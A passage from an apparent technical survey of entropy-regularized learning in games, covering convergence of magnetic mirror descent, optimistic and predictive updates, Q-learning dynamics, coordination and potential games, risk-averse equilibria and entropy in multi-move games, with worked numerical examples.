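where the angle brackets multiply matching components and add them up. In the running game, with z = (p, q), the payoffs contribute exactly zero to the left side. The game without a bonus is therefore monotone, which requires only μ = 0, but not strongly monotone. The bonus contributes α times the change in each player's log odds multiplied by the change in its probability. Log odds rise by at least 4 per unit of probability, so the condition holds with μ = 4α. It rules out a second equilibrium and gives play a pull toward the one that exists.

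Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) used this argument in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* to prove that Boltzmann Q-learning converges. Each player keeps a running estimate of each action's value and plays the softmax of the estimates. In continuous time, the player's log odds follow the equations above. The theorem covers networks of players in which each pair of neighbors plays a game and a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs is zero. From any starting point that gives every action positive probability, the current policies converge exponentially fast to a unique QRE, even if the original game has many Nash equilibria with different payoffs. Each player can have its own temperature.

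The theorem requires every temperature to be positive. If all are zero, the equations reduce to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, which are multiplicative weights in continuous time, and play cycles. In the running game, a bonus for one player would stop the cycling, because that player's damping eventually affects both. In larger networks, a bonus for only one player may not be enough, and Leonardos and colleagues describe cases in which play settles into a cycle because some players don't explore.

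The continuous-time model assumes that players try their actions many times between policy changes, so they respond to expected rewards. It leaves out the finite steps and noisy rewards of actual training.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Finite steps are the subject of magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced. They call the reference policy ρ the magnet. The algorithm includes both penalties, so each player's next policy maximizes

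Σ π(a) q_t(a) − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

By the same argument as for the best response in the previous section, the quantity q_t(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − (1/η) log(π(a)/π_t(a)) must be the same for every action. Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in log π(a) gives

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) ρ(a)^{αη} exp(η q_t(a))]^{1/(1+αη)}.

For two actions, this is simpler in log odds:

new log odds = (old log odds + αη × reference log odds + η × payoff difference) / (1 + αη).

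If the log odds stop changing, η cancels from this equation, leaving the regularized best response from the previous section. Each update moves the player's log odds a fraction αη/(1 + αη) of the way from their current values to those of its regularized best response against the opponent's current policy. As η grows, this fraction approaches one, and the rule approaches the repeated softmax responses that produced widening swings in the running game.

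A hand calculation can use uniform reference and initial strategies, with α = 1 and η = 0.25, which make the fraction 0.2.

1. At q = 0.5, the row player's first action is better by 0.5. Its new log odds are (0 + 0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0.1, so p = 0.525. The column player's first action is worse by 0.5, so its log odds are −0.1 and q = 0.475.
2. The payoff differences are now 0.375 for the row player and −0.625 for the column player. The new log odds are (0.1 + 0.094)/1.25 = 0.155 and (−0.1 − 0.156)/1.25 = −0.205, so p = 0.539 and q = 0.449.

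The table continues both this run and the run of multiplicative weights from the same start with the same step size.

| Step | p and q without a reference penalty | p and q with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.531, 0.469 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.553, 0.428 | 0.539, 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.536, 0.294 | 0.534, 0.390 |
| 10 | 0.307, 0.230 | 0.490, 0.373 |
| 20 | 0.400, 0.691 | 0.488, 0.394 |

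The QRE at α = 1 is (0.489, 0.391). Play still turns around the equilibrium, but each turn is smaller than the last.

The theorem of Sokota and colleagues covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let L be the largest absolute payoff, z_t the pair of policies at step t, and z\* the regularized equilibrium. If both players update at the same time with a step size η ≤ α/L², then

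KL(z\*‖z_{t+1}) ≤ KL(z\*‖z_1) / (1 + ηα)^t,

where the divergence is summed over the two players. The result concerns the last iterate, and it holds for non-uniform references as well as uniform ones. Optimization researchers call this linear convergence, since the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

The step size η is limited because both players update at once, so each responds to a policy that the other is about to leave. If they could respond to each other's next policies, the payoff terms would cancel, as they do in continuous time. The proof splits the error from using the old policies into two parts. The first depends on how far the policies moved during the step, and the penalty on change offsets it. The second is at most η²L² times the remaining distance from the equilibrium. The reference penalty contributes a decrease of ηα times that distance, which is enough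 to offset the second part if η²L² ≤ ηα, or η ≤ α/L². At α = 0, no positive step size satisfies this condition.

In the running game L = 2, so the largest step size the theorem allows at α = 1 is 0.25. Each step then divides the bound on KL divergence by 1.25, and reducing the bound 100-fold takes 21 steps. At α = 0.2 the largest step size is 0.05, each step divides the bound by only 1.01, and the same reduction takes 463 steps. Lowering the temperature by a factor of 5 therefore brings the equilibrium closer to Nash but makes the guaranteed convergence about 22 times slower. For small α, the number of steps grows as (L/α)².

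These are upper bounds. In the run above, the divergence falls a hundredfold in 13 steps, while the bound is 21. Part of the gap comes from L, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the policies but can change L. Subtracting 0.5 from each payoff in the running game reduces L to 1.5, which allows a step size of 0.44 at α = 1 and guarantees the hundredfold reduction in 13 steps.

Play can still converge when the step size exceeds the theorem's limit. In the running example, play close to the equilibrium spirals inward for step sizes up to about 4.1 at α = 1 and about 0.28 at α = 0.2, and spirals outward for larger ones.

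Sokota and colleagues also apply the algorithm to games with many moves and to deep reinforcement learning. They vary the temperature or the reference during training to reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Predicting the opponent's next policy

Another way to deal with out-of-date information is to predict the opponent's next policy. Cen and colleagues start from an idealized rule in which each player responds to the policy the opponent will hold after the update. This rule converges for any step size up to 1/α, and at exactly 1/α it reaches the QRE in one step. The rule can't be implemented directly because each player's update requires the result of the other's. Their two algorithms therefore replace the unknown policy with a prediction, a technique known in optimization as extragradient.

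In the first algorithm, the predictive update method (PU), both players make a trial update. They then return to their previous policies and make the real update using their payoffs against the opponent's trial policy. In the running game at α = 1, with the largest step size that Cen and colleagues allow, the trial update from even splits gives (0.525, 0.475), the same as magnetic mirror descent. The real update gives (0.519, 0.469). The row player moves less toward its first action than in the trial update because the column player is moving away from its own first action. The column player moves further from its first action because the row player is moving toward its own.

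PU evaluates the payoffs twice per step. The second algorithm, a regularized version of optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), evaluates them only once because its trial update reuses the payoffs from the previous step's real update.

Both algorithms converge linearly to the QRE in the last iterate. Their largest allowed step sizes stay roughly constant as α falls, while the limit for magnetic mirror descent shrinks in proportion to α. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy therefore grows as L/α, compared with (L/α)² for magnetic mirror descent. The table shows how many payoff evaluations per player guarantee a hundredfold cut in KL divergence in the running game, with L = 2 and the largest step size each theorem allows.

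| α | Magnetic mirror descent | PU | OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 463 | 190 | 182 |
| 0.02 | about 46,000 | 1,848 | 1,840 |

The number of actions hardly affects these rates. Cen and colleagues show that, starting from uniform policies, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of actions. They also bound the error in the logarithm of every action's probability, so the guarantee covers rare actions too.

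When α is small enough, the QRE is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithms of Cen and colleagues can therefore bring exploitability below ε in a number of steps proportional to L/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the same reasoning, magnetic mirror descent with a fixed temperature is guaranteed to do so in a number of steps proportional to (L/ε)².

Optimistic multiplicative weights can also prevent cycling without a reference penalty or an entropy bonus. Proofs that assume a unique Nash equilibrium show that its last iterate converges to that equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reviews its convergence rates. The exploitability of its average policies falls in proportion to 1/T in every two-player zero-sum game, but a recent lower bound shows that its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the payoffs. With the entropy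 bonus, Cen and colleagues need no assumption about the number of Nash equilibria, and the rate depends on the payoffs only through L/α, but play converges to the QRE rather than to a Nash equilibrium.

Cen and colleagues also show that a player using regularized OMWU with a decreasing step size has regret that grows only as log T, whatever the opponent does. Regret here means the shortfall, in regularized payoff, from the best fixed policy in hindsight. This result bounds total performance over T rounds and doesn't imply that either player's policy converges.

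### Responding to past play

In stochastic fictitious play, each player plays a softmax response to the opponent's past frequencies of play rather than to the opponent's current policy. Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2002 theorem shows that these frequencies converge to the regularized equilibrium in zero-sum games. Each player's current policy is a continuous function of the frequencies, so it converges too, which ordinary fictitious play does not guarantee. The theorem is asymptotic and gives no bound on the number of rounds needed.

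Faizal and colleagues prove that the policies under a closely related rule reach an exploitability of ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The players see each other's full policies, and each mixes a small amount of its softmax response into its current policy. Magnetic mirror descent is similar but averages log odds instead of probabilities. Moving all the way to the softmax response works only at high temperatures, where small changes in one player's policy produce even smaller changes in the other's response. In the running game, this requires α above about 1.2. A good approximation to Nash requires a much lower temperature, so the players take partial steps.

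### Experiments on Diplomacy stage games

Sokota and colleagues compared magnetic mirror descent with PU and OMWU on four games derived from a two-player version of Diplomacy without communication. Diplomacy is a board game, normally for seven players, in which everyone moves at the same time. Each of the four games was a single turn, treated as a one-move game, with payoffs from 0 to 1 taken from an existing open-source value function that estimates how good a position is. Two of the games had 50 actions per player, one had 35 for one player and 43 for the other, and the smallest had 4 per player.

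After every update, each player received the exact expected payoff of each of its actions. The researchers computed the QRE separately with Newton's method and measured the KL divergence of the current policies from it. All three algorithms converged exponentially, and faster at higher temperatures, as the theorems predict. Magnetic mirror descent was the fastest, and the order was the reverse of the one suggested by the worst-case guarantees at low temperatures. At α = 0.1 with payoffs of at most 1, the KL divergence is guaranteed to fall a hundredfold within 463 evaluations for magnetic mirror descent, 190 for PU and 182 for OMWU.

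The size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, each algorithm ran at the largest step size its theorem allows, but the researchers report that all three converged faster with larger steps, so tuned versions might rank differently. Second, the comparison counts two payoff evaluations per update for OMWU and one for PU, whereas Cen and colleagues give one for OMWU and two for PU. If the plots use the comparison's count, they make OMWU look slower than it is and PU look faster, and correcting them would widen the lead over PU.

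### Learning only from one's own rewards

Most reinforcement learners see only the reward for the action they took, so they have to estimate the value of each action. Sokota and colleagues use a standard estimate. If the player took action a, which had probability π(a), and received reward r, the estimate is r/π(a) for a and zero for every other action. This is correct on average because dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the player takes the action. But the estimate is noisy, since an action with probability 0.01 and a reward of 1 gets an estimate of 100 one time in a hundred and zero otherwise.

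The researchers repeated the Diplomacy experiments with these estimates, using step sizes proportional to 1/√t and 30 runs per setting. None of the three algorithms had a convergence guarantee here, but the current policies of all three moved toward the QRE. Magnetic mirror descent compared well at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, while OMWU did best at 0.5 in every game except the smallest. Reducing the noise generally made magnetic mirror descent converge faster. The researchers did this either by subtracting a running estimate of each action's value without introducing bias, or by using the running estimates directly, which introduced some bias. The second option is closer to deep reinforcement learning, where a network's value estimates are also biased.

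Faizal and colleagues prove a guarantee for players who see only their own rewards. The players take small steps toward the softmax of their value estimates and divide each correction to an estimate by the probability of the action taken. This division makes the noise in the corrections grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. An entropy bonus keeps every probability above a minimum, but that minimum is extremely small at low temperatures. At α = 0.1, for example, softmax gives an action valued 3 below the best one a probability of about one in ten trillion.

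In an earlier analysis of similar dynamics, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a bound that grows exponentially in 1/ε unless players also explore in some additional way. Faizal and colleagues avoid both the extra exploration and the exponential growth by starting from uniform policies, tracking how quickly the probabilities can shrink, and letting the value estimates and policies change at different speeds. Their bound on the number of rounds is roughly (1/ε)⁸, so reducing exploitability tenfold multiplies it by about 100 million, compared with 100 for players who see each other's policies. Smoothed learning from one's own rewards can therefore reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, but the bound is too large to predict how long training would take in practice.

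## Cooperative and general-sum games

The convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games depend on the two players' payoff terms canceling. Most settings with several learners, from seven-player Diplomacy to groups of language-model agents, lack this property. A game may then have several QREs, with the starting point determining which one learning reaches, or a single QRE that learning never reaches. A high enough temperature prevents both problems, but it can keep play far from any desirable Nash equilibrium.

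### Several equilibria in a coordination game

Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This game has three Nash equilibria: both players always play the first action, both always play the second, or both mix evenly, in which case they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average.

Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of playing the first action. The first action beats the second by 2q − 1 for the row player and by 2p − 1 for the column player, so with entropy bonuses a QRE must satisfy

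log(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/α and log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1)/α.

The two probabilities must be equal. Each player's response rises with the other's probability, so if p were above q, the row player would be responding to the lower of the two probabilities and p would have to be below q. Writing m = 2p − 1 turns the two conditions into one:

m = tanh(m/(2α)),

where tanh is the S-shaped function (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). The even mix, m = 0, is always a solution. The curve on the right has slope 1/(2α) at zero and flattens on both sides. If α is 0.5 or more, the slope is at most 1 and the curve never meets the line m again. If α is below 0.5, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once more on each side, which adds two QREs.

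| α | Probability of the favored action at the two coordinated QREs | Expected payoff there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | no coordinated QRE | – |
| 0.49 | 0.621 | 0.530 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.752 |
| 0.25 | 0.979 | 0.958 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) derives the same equation for a single population choosing between two actions and proves that it has one solution above the threshold and three below. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) reports the same change from three rest points to one in two-action games with several Nash equilibria, including when the players have different temperatures.

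Exploitability is a poor guide to payoffs here. The even mix is an exact Nash equilibrium, so its exploitability is zero, but each player earns only 0.5. At a coordinated QRE with α = 0.25, each player earns 0.958. Each could still gain 0.02 by never playing the rarer action, so total exploitability is 0.04.

### How the starting point selects the outcome

Suppose α = 0.25 and each update moves both players' log odds one-fifth of the way toward their softmax responses. If the row player starts at p = 0.60 and the column player at q = 0.45, both probabilities are about 0.56 after 5 updates, 0.65 after 10 and 0.92 after 20. They approach 0.979. If the column player starts at 0.35 instead, both probabilities fall toward 0.021, and the players coordinate on the second action.

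The outcome depends on whether p + q starts above or below 1. If it starts above 1, the sum of the two players' log odds is positive, and so is the sum of their payoff differences. The log odds therefore still have a positive sum after the next update, so play can't cross to the other side. If p + q starts at exactly 1, play approaches the even mix, but any small error pushes it to one side. At α = 1, every starting point leads to the even mix.

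Changing the temperature during training can also determine which equilibrium the learners reach. Suppose matching on the first action pays 2 and matching on the second pays 1. The first action's advantage is then 3q − 1, where q is the probability that the other player chooses it. At low temperatures there is a QRE near each pure equilibrium, but the one near the second action disappears once the temperature α exceeds about 0.32. If two learners have settled on the second action at α = 0.1, raising α to 0.4 moves them to the only remaining QRE, where both play the first action 99 percent of the time. They stay with the first action when α is lowered again, so each earns about 2 instead of 1.

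The same schedule can also lower the players' payoffs. Suppose instead that the first action always pays 2, while the second pays 3 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. The first action's advantage is 2 − 3(1 − q), which is again 3q − 1, so the policies move exactly as before, but this time the players go from a payoff of about 3 to a payoff of 2. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that a period of exploration can multiply or divide every player's eventual payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. The outcome therefore depends on the temperatures along the way as well as the final one.

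### Uniqueness at high temperatures

At high temperatures, a change in one player's policy produces a smaller change in the other's response. For two actions, the slope of softmax with respect to the payoff difference is p(1 − p)/α, which is at most 1/(4α). In the coordination game, the payoff difference changes by 2 for each unit of the opponent's probability. A change in one player's policy therefore changes the other's response by at most 1/(2α) times as much.

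If α is above 0.5, this factor is below 1, and the map from the players' strategies to their softmax responses is a contraction. Each time the players switch to their softmax responses, the distance between runs from any two starting points shrinks by at least this factor, so both runs approach the same point. That point is the only QRE, because two QREs would both stay fixed and the distance between them would not shrink.

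Wang extends the argument to any number of actions. Let W be the matrix that turns the players' policies into the payoffs of all their actions. Two kinds of change in W have no effect on play: those that raise all of a player's payoffs equally, since softmax ignores them, and those that matter only for probabilities that don't sum to one. After removing both, let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W can magnify a change in the policies. Softmax itself magnifies a change in payoffs by at most 1/(2α). If all players share one temperature, there is a unique QRE, and repeated softmax responses converge to it from anywhere, whenever

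α > ‖W‖/2.

Older proofs bounded softmax's sensitivity by 1/α, which doubled the required temperature. The theorem applies when each action's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the other players' policies. This includes every two-player game and games on networks with pairwise interactions, but not games in which a payoff depends on the combination of two opponents' actions.

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) gives another guarantee, which covers games of any kind, for the continuous-time Q-learning equations of the previous section. Let δ be the most that one player can change the payoff of any of another player's actions by switching its own action. With N players, play converges to a unique QRE if α > δ(N − 1). In the proof, the entropy bonus then outweighs the payoff terms that no longer cancel.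 For a seven-player game such as Diplomacy, the condition becomes α > 6δ.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze discrete updates in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*. Natural policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts each gradient step for the geometry of the policies. When every agent applies it independently with an entropy bonus weighted by α, the update is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference, except that the step size η is scaled so that each update moves the log odds a fraction ηα of the way to the softmax response. The result assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and requires α > 2K, where K is the total number of actions over all players. The gap to the QRE is measured by how much any player could gain in regularized payoff, and the bound on this gap is multiplied by 1 − η(α − 2K) at each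 update. The paper's stated limit on η allows steps that overshoot the softmax response. One inequality in the proof fails for those steps, but the argument holds for η up to 1/α.

The next table applies the three conditions to the coordination game, the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (payoffs 7, 4, 12 and 0), and a ring of 100 players who each play the coordination game with both neighbors. For games with rewards above 1, the figure for Sun and colleagues is adjusted for the larger scale.

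| Game | Sun and colleagues | Hussain and colleagues | Wang | Where the QRE is actually unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | α > 8 | α > 1 | α > 0.5 | α ≥ 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | α > 96 | α > 8 | α > 0.25 | every positive α |
| Ring of 100 players | α > 800 | α > 99 | α > 1 | α ≥ 1 |

Wang's condition is exact in two of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is tighter because it ignores payoff changes that affect both actions equally. A partner's cooperation raises the payoff of cooperating by 7 and of defecting by 8, but only the difference of 1 affects the choice. Wang calls the constant in the condition sharp because no proof that uses only ‖W‖ and the maximum sensitivity of softmax can improve it. Some games, including the prisoner's dilemma, still have a unique QRE at much lower temperatures.

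The condition of Hussain and colleagues grows with the number of players on the ring, even though each player has only two neighbors. This led to later work on networks, including *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), which derives convergence conditions for network games with many players.

### The price of a guarantee

A temperature high enough for a guarantee can make play nearly random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds of one action over another are at most exp(1/α). At α = 8, the lowest temperature that Sun and colleagues' condition allows in a game with two actions per player, no action can be played with probability above 0.531, whatever the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates 49 percent of the time under their condition and 37 percent under that of Hussain and colleagues, although neither player cooperates at the Nash equilibrium. At Wang's threshold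 of 0.25, the probability of cooperation is about one in ten million.

The coordination game has only one QRE at high temperatures α, and it is the Nash equilibrium with the lowest payoff. A better analysis cannot remove this limitation, because the QRE stops being unique as soon as α is low enough to make coordination worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption prevents the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium. Their experiments suggest that many games need much less regularization than the theorem requires. In a game with random rewards and three agents, who had 3, 4 and 5 actions, learning failed to converge with little or no entropy bonus but converged at α of about 0.1, whereas the theorem requires 24. The step-size formula they report is negative at α = 0.1, so this run must have used a different step size, which makes the result harder to interpret. In a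 second experiment, five agents on a ring played random zero-sum games with their neighbors. They came close to a Nash equilibrium with moderate regularization and converged to a point further from it with heavy regularization.

### Potential games

A game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of all players' actions such that, when one player alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Cooperative games in which all players receive the same reward are potential games, with the shared reward as Φ. In other potential games, players can have different rewards.

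An entropy bonus preserves this structure. Each player's bonus depends only on its own policy, so the function

Φ_α = Φ + α × (the sum of the players' entropies)

tracks the regularized payoffs. In the coordination game, Φ_α is a surface over p and q. Above α = 0.5 it has one peak, at the even mix. At α = 0.25 it has two peaks of height 1.010 at the coordinated QREs, and the even mix, at 0.847, is a saddle between them. Learning that always moves uphill therefore reaches a QRE even though there are several. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that continuous-time Q-learning converges to the set of QREs in weighted potential games, where each player's payoff changes may be a fixed multiple of the changes in Φ. Every agent can have its own temperature.

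Discrete simultaneous steps can still go downhill. At α = 0.25, suppose the row player starts at 0.979, the column player starts at 0.021, and both repeatedly switch all the way to their softmax responses. They exchange policies at every step, fail to match about 96 percent of the time and never settle. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, show that Φ_α never falls if the step size η is at most

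1/(2(min(√N, 2Φ_max) + α)),

where N is the number of agents and Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max. In the coordination game at α = 0.25, this lets an update move the log odds about 7.5 percent of the way to the softmax response. The run described earlier moved them 20 percent of the way and still converged.

Φ_α is bounded, and each update raises it by an amount that grows with the size of the policy change, so the changes must eventually become small. Cen and colleagues use this to bound the average gap to a QRE, which falls below ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/(α²ε²). Setting α = ε/(2 log n), where n is the number of actions per agent, gives an approximate Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε⁴ updates. When all agents share one reward, the bound doesn't grow with the number of agents and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. Because the bound is on an average over training,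 it guarantees that the agents reach a good approximation at some point, but the last policies may not be the best ones.

Another test used a game with four agents, 20 actions each and a random potential. The agents approached a QRE faster with α = 0.01 than with α = 0.001, but exploitability stopped improving early. With α = 0.001, exploitability fell much lower. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so agents with a shared reward can still settle on a poor convention.

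### Cycles and chaos

Lloyd Shapley published a game in 1964 in which learning by best responses to past play never settles. In one version, each player has three actions arranged in a circle. The row player earns 1 if the two actions match, and the column player earns 1 if its action is one place ahead of the row player's. Each player earns 0 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability and earn 1/3 on average.

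At every temperature, the even mix is also the only QRE. Suppose the column player plays one action at least as often as any other. The row player then does best by matching it, which makes the next action along the column player's best choice. The column player must therefore play that action just as often as the first, and repeating the argument shows that all three are equally likely.

In the continuous-time equations, learning reaches this QRE only if the temperature α is high enough. Near the even mix, the payoffs make small deviations rotate and grow at a rate of 1/6, while the entropy bonus shrinks them at a rate of α. The equilibrium is therefore stable against small disturbances when α is above 1/6. When α is below 1/6, play spirals away from almost every starting point and never settles, because there is no other QRE. A unique QRE therefore doesn't guarantee convergence. The general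 guarantees are again conservative, since Wang's condition guarantees convergence here only for α > 0.5, and Hussain and colleagues' condition only for α > 1.

Rock-paper-scissors also has three actions and a cycle of best responses, but it is zero-sum. Leonardos and colleagues found that learning converged in this game even if only one player explored.

The cycle in Shapley's game can give the players higher payoffs than the equilibrium. At low temperatures, the players spend most of each cycle at pairs of actions where one of them earns 1. First they match, then the column player moves one place ahead, then the row player catches up. Their total payoff is therefore usually close to 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, where both mix evenly over their actions. Hussain and colleagues give a general condition under which learning that doesn't converge yields a higher average total payoff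 than the equilibrium. In their experiments, raising the temperature until play converged sometimes lowered everyone's payoff. A designer who wants the agents to earn high payoffs may therefore not want them to converge.

Play can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting policies lead to completely different paths. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* cites an early example from Sato and colleagues in 2002 and a 2013 result by Galla and Farmer that a close relative of Q-learning becomes chaotic in classes of two-player games. For large random games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports a unique fixed point at high temperatures. Below a critical temperature, the behavior depends on the correlation between the players' payoffs, and if it is positive, play converges to one of several fixed points. In a 2024 study of network games, Hussain and colleagues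 cite results in which small departures from the zero-sum condition are enough to prevent convergence, and conclude that non-convergence appears to be the norm in general-sum games.

### When only the update is regularized

Penalizing each change of policy, rather than distance from a fixed reference policy, changes which outcomes are stable. In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) study players who add up each action's payoffs over time and choose the policy that maximizes this total minus a regularizer. With entropy as the regularizer, this is multiplicative weights. The regularizer stays fixed while the totals grow, so its influence fades and play can approach a pure policy.

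Boone and Mertikopoulos's main result is about the set of all policies that use only certain chosen actions for each player. They prove that such a set is stable and attracts nearby play if and only if it is closed under better replies, meaning that when everyone plays within the set, any player who switches to an action outside it does worse. With entropy as the regularizer, play approaches the set at a geometric rate, even when players see only their own rewards.

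If the set contains one action per player, the condition describes a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. The coordination game has two of these. Without a reference penalty, play that starts near either one converges to it, whereas with an entropy bonus of α = 0.25 the probability of the equilibrium action levels off at 0.979. The starting point still determines which action the players agree on. In Shapley's game, no proper subset of the actions is closed under better replies, so the theorem doesn't narrow down the outcome.

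Intermediate cases show what the theorem leaves open. Suppose we give each player a third action in the two-by-two zero-sum game of the earlier sections, and anyone who plays it pays the other player 10. The players' first two actions form a closed set. Learners near this set abandon the third action but keep cycling between the other two.

Players who use these methods have no average regret in the long run, so the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions from which no player could gain by committing in advance to a single action. Boone and Mertikopoulos note that this condition can be weak, citing an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players have no regret at any time but use only strictly dominated actions.

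Noise makes pure policies even more likely. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the payoffs in a continuous-time version of these methods. In every game and at every noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure policy in finite time. Play can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so it can't converge in games without one. The result about closed sets still holds with noise. A fixed entropy bonus would change this behavior, because it pulls the log odds back toward zero after each shock.

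### Adding risk aversion

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is hard even with full knowledge of the payoffs, and computer scientists doubt that a fast general algorithm exists. A low temperature doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a QRE with small α is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and a fast method for finding one in every game would also be a fast method for approximating Nash equilibria.

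Eric Mazumdar and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make the players risk-averse as well as boundedly rational. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe the idea and extend it to games with many steps. Each player evaluates its policy as if an imaginary adversary could change the opponents' behavior to hurt it, at a cost that rises with the distance from what the opponents actually do. If the cost is a KL divergence with weight 1/γ, the value of a policy π is

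−(1/γ) log Σ ρ(b) exp(−γ u(π, b)),

where b runs over the opponents' joint actions, ρ(b) is the probability that they play b, and u(π, b) is the player's expected payoff. The adversary's choice has the same form as the best response under a KL penalty, with the opponents' real policies as the reference. As γ approaches zero, the value becomes the ordinary expected payoff, and as γ grows it approaches the worst case. Adding an entropy bonus with temperature α and requiring every player to respond optimally gives a risk-averse QRE.

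Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, with enough risk aversion and a high enough temperature, ordinary no-regret learning can compute a risk-averse QRE. They treat each player's adversary as another player, which turns a game with n players into one with 2n. Each original player's payoff depends on its own adversary's choice, and the two have opposite interests, as in a zero-sum game. The original players affect one another only through the adversaries' costs. No-regret learning efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game, which under these conditions yields a risk-averse QRE of the original game.

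In the coordination game, risk aversion can make the QRE unique but lower the players' payoffs. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, always playing the first action earns 0.5 on average, but a player with γ = 1 values it at only 0.38. The same player values an even mix at 0.5, because its expected payoff is the same whatever the opponent does. Risk aversion therefore favors hedging. At α = 0.3, the game has three QREs without risk aversion, and the players earn 0.91 at two of them. With γ = 1, only the even mix remains, and they earn 0.5.

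Gonzales and colleagues prove that the whole equilibrium of their model, like a single softmax response, varies smoothly with the estimated payoffs, while Nash equilibria can change abruptly. This stability under estimation error matters in games with many steps, where the learner has to estimate the value of every later position.

Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm computes a risk-averse QRE at each step from estimated values and has a regret bound. Players can be averse to risk from both their opponents' actions and chance events in the environment. On multi-agent coordination benchmarks, the resulting agents performed competitively when paired with copies of themselves. They were substantially more robust than Nash-based agents in cross-play, where agents work with partners from outside their own training run. The researchers describe a trade-off between expected performance and robustness,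 with Nash play as the limit in which both risk aversion and the entropy bonus vanish.

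## Games with many moves and deep reinforcement learning

In a one-move game, each player has one policy with one entropy, so an entropy bonus has only one meaning. In a game with several moves, a player chooses at every decision point it reaches, and there are at least three ways to count the entropy of those choices. These methods give different equilibria at the same temperature α. Standard deep reinforcement learning code comes closest to one of the methods, while the strongest convergence proofs mostly cover the other two.

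### Three ways to count entropy

Suppose a player first chooses to stop or continue. If the player continues, it sees the result of a fair coin flip and then chooses left or right. Every outcome has the same payoff, so only the entropy bonus affects the player's choices.

A designer can apply the bonus to whole plans. A plan gives an instruction for every decision the player could face, so the player makes only one choice, which plan to follow. The player here has five plans: stop, or continue with one of the four combinations of left and right after heads and tails. If all five are equally good, softmax gives each a probability of 20 percent, so the player continues 80 percent of the time. When every player uses softmax to respond to the others, the result is a normal-form QRE.

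The agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1998, instead applies a separate softmax at each decision point, as if a different agent made each choice. An action's value is its ordinary expected payoff, given how everyone, including the player, will play afterwards. Stopping and continuing have the same value here, so the player continues 50 percent of the time. Sokota and colleagues note that the AQRE of a game with several moves generally differs from its normal-form QRE.

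In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the value of continuing also includes the bonus the player expects to earn later. In this example, that bonus is α log 2, which doubles the odds of continuing and raises its probability to 67 percent.

The table gives the probability of continuing in this example, and in a version where stopping pays 1 more than any other outcome.

| How the bonus counts | All outcomes pay the same | Stopping pays 1 more, α = 1 |
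|---|---|---|
| Entropy over plans (normal-form QRE) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entropy added to rewards (maximum entropy) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Separate softmax at each decision (AQRE) | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Irrelevant information can greatly affect entropy over plans. If a ten-sided die replaces the coin, the player has 1,024 plans that continue and one that stops, so it continues 99.9 percent of the time when all outcomes pay the same. The other two figures stay at 67 and 50 percent. The result also depends on how plans are counted. Sokota and colleagues use the reduced list, which merges plans that differ only in their instructions for decisions that never arise. A full list for the coin game would contain four versions of stopping, and the player would then continue only half the time.

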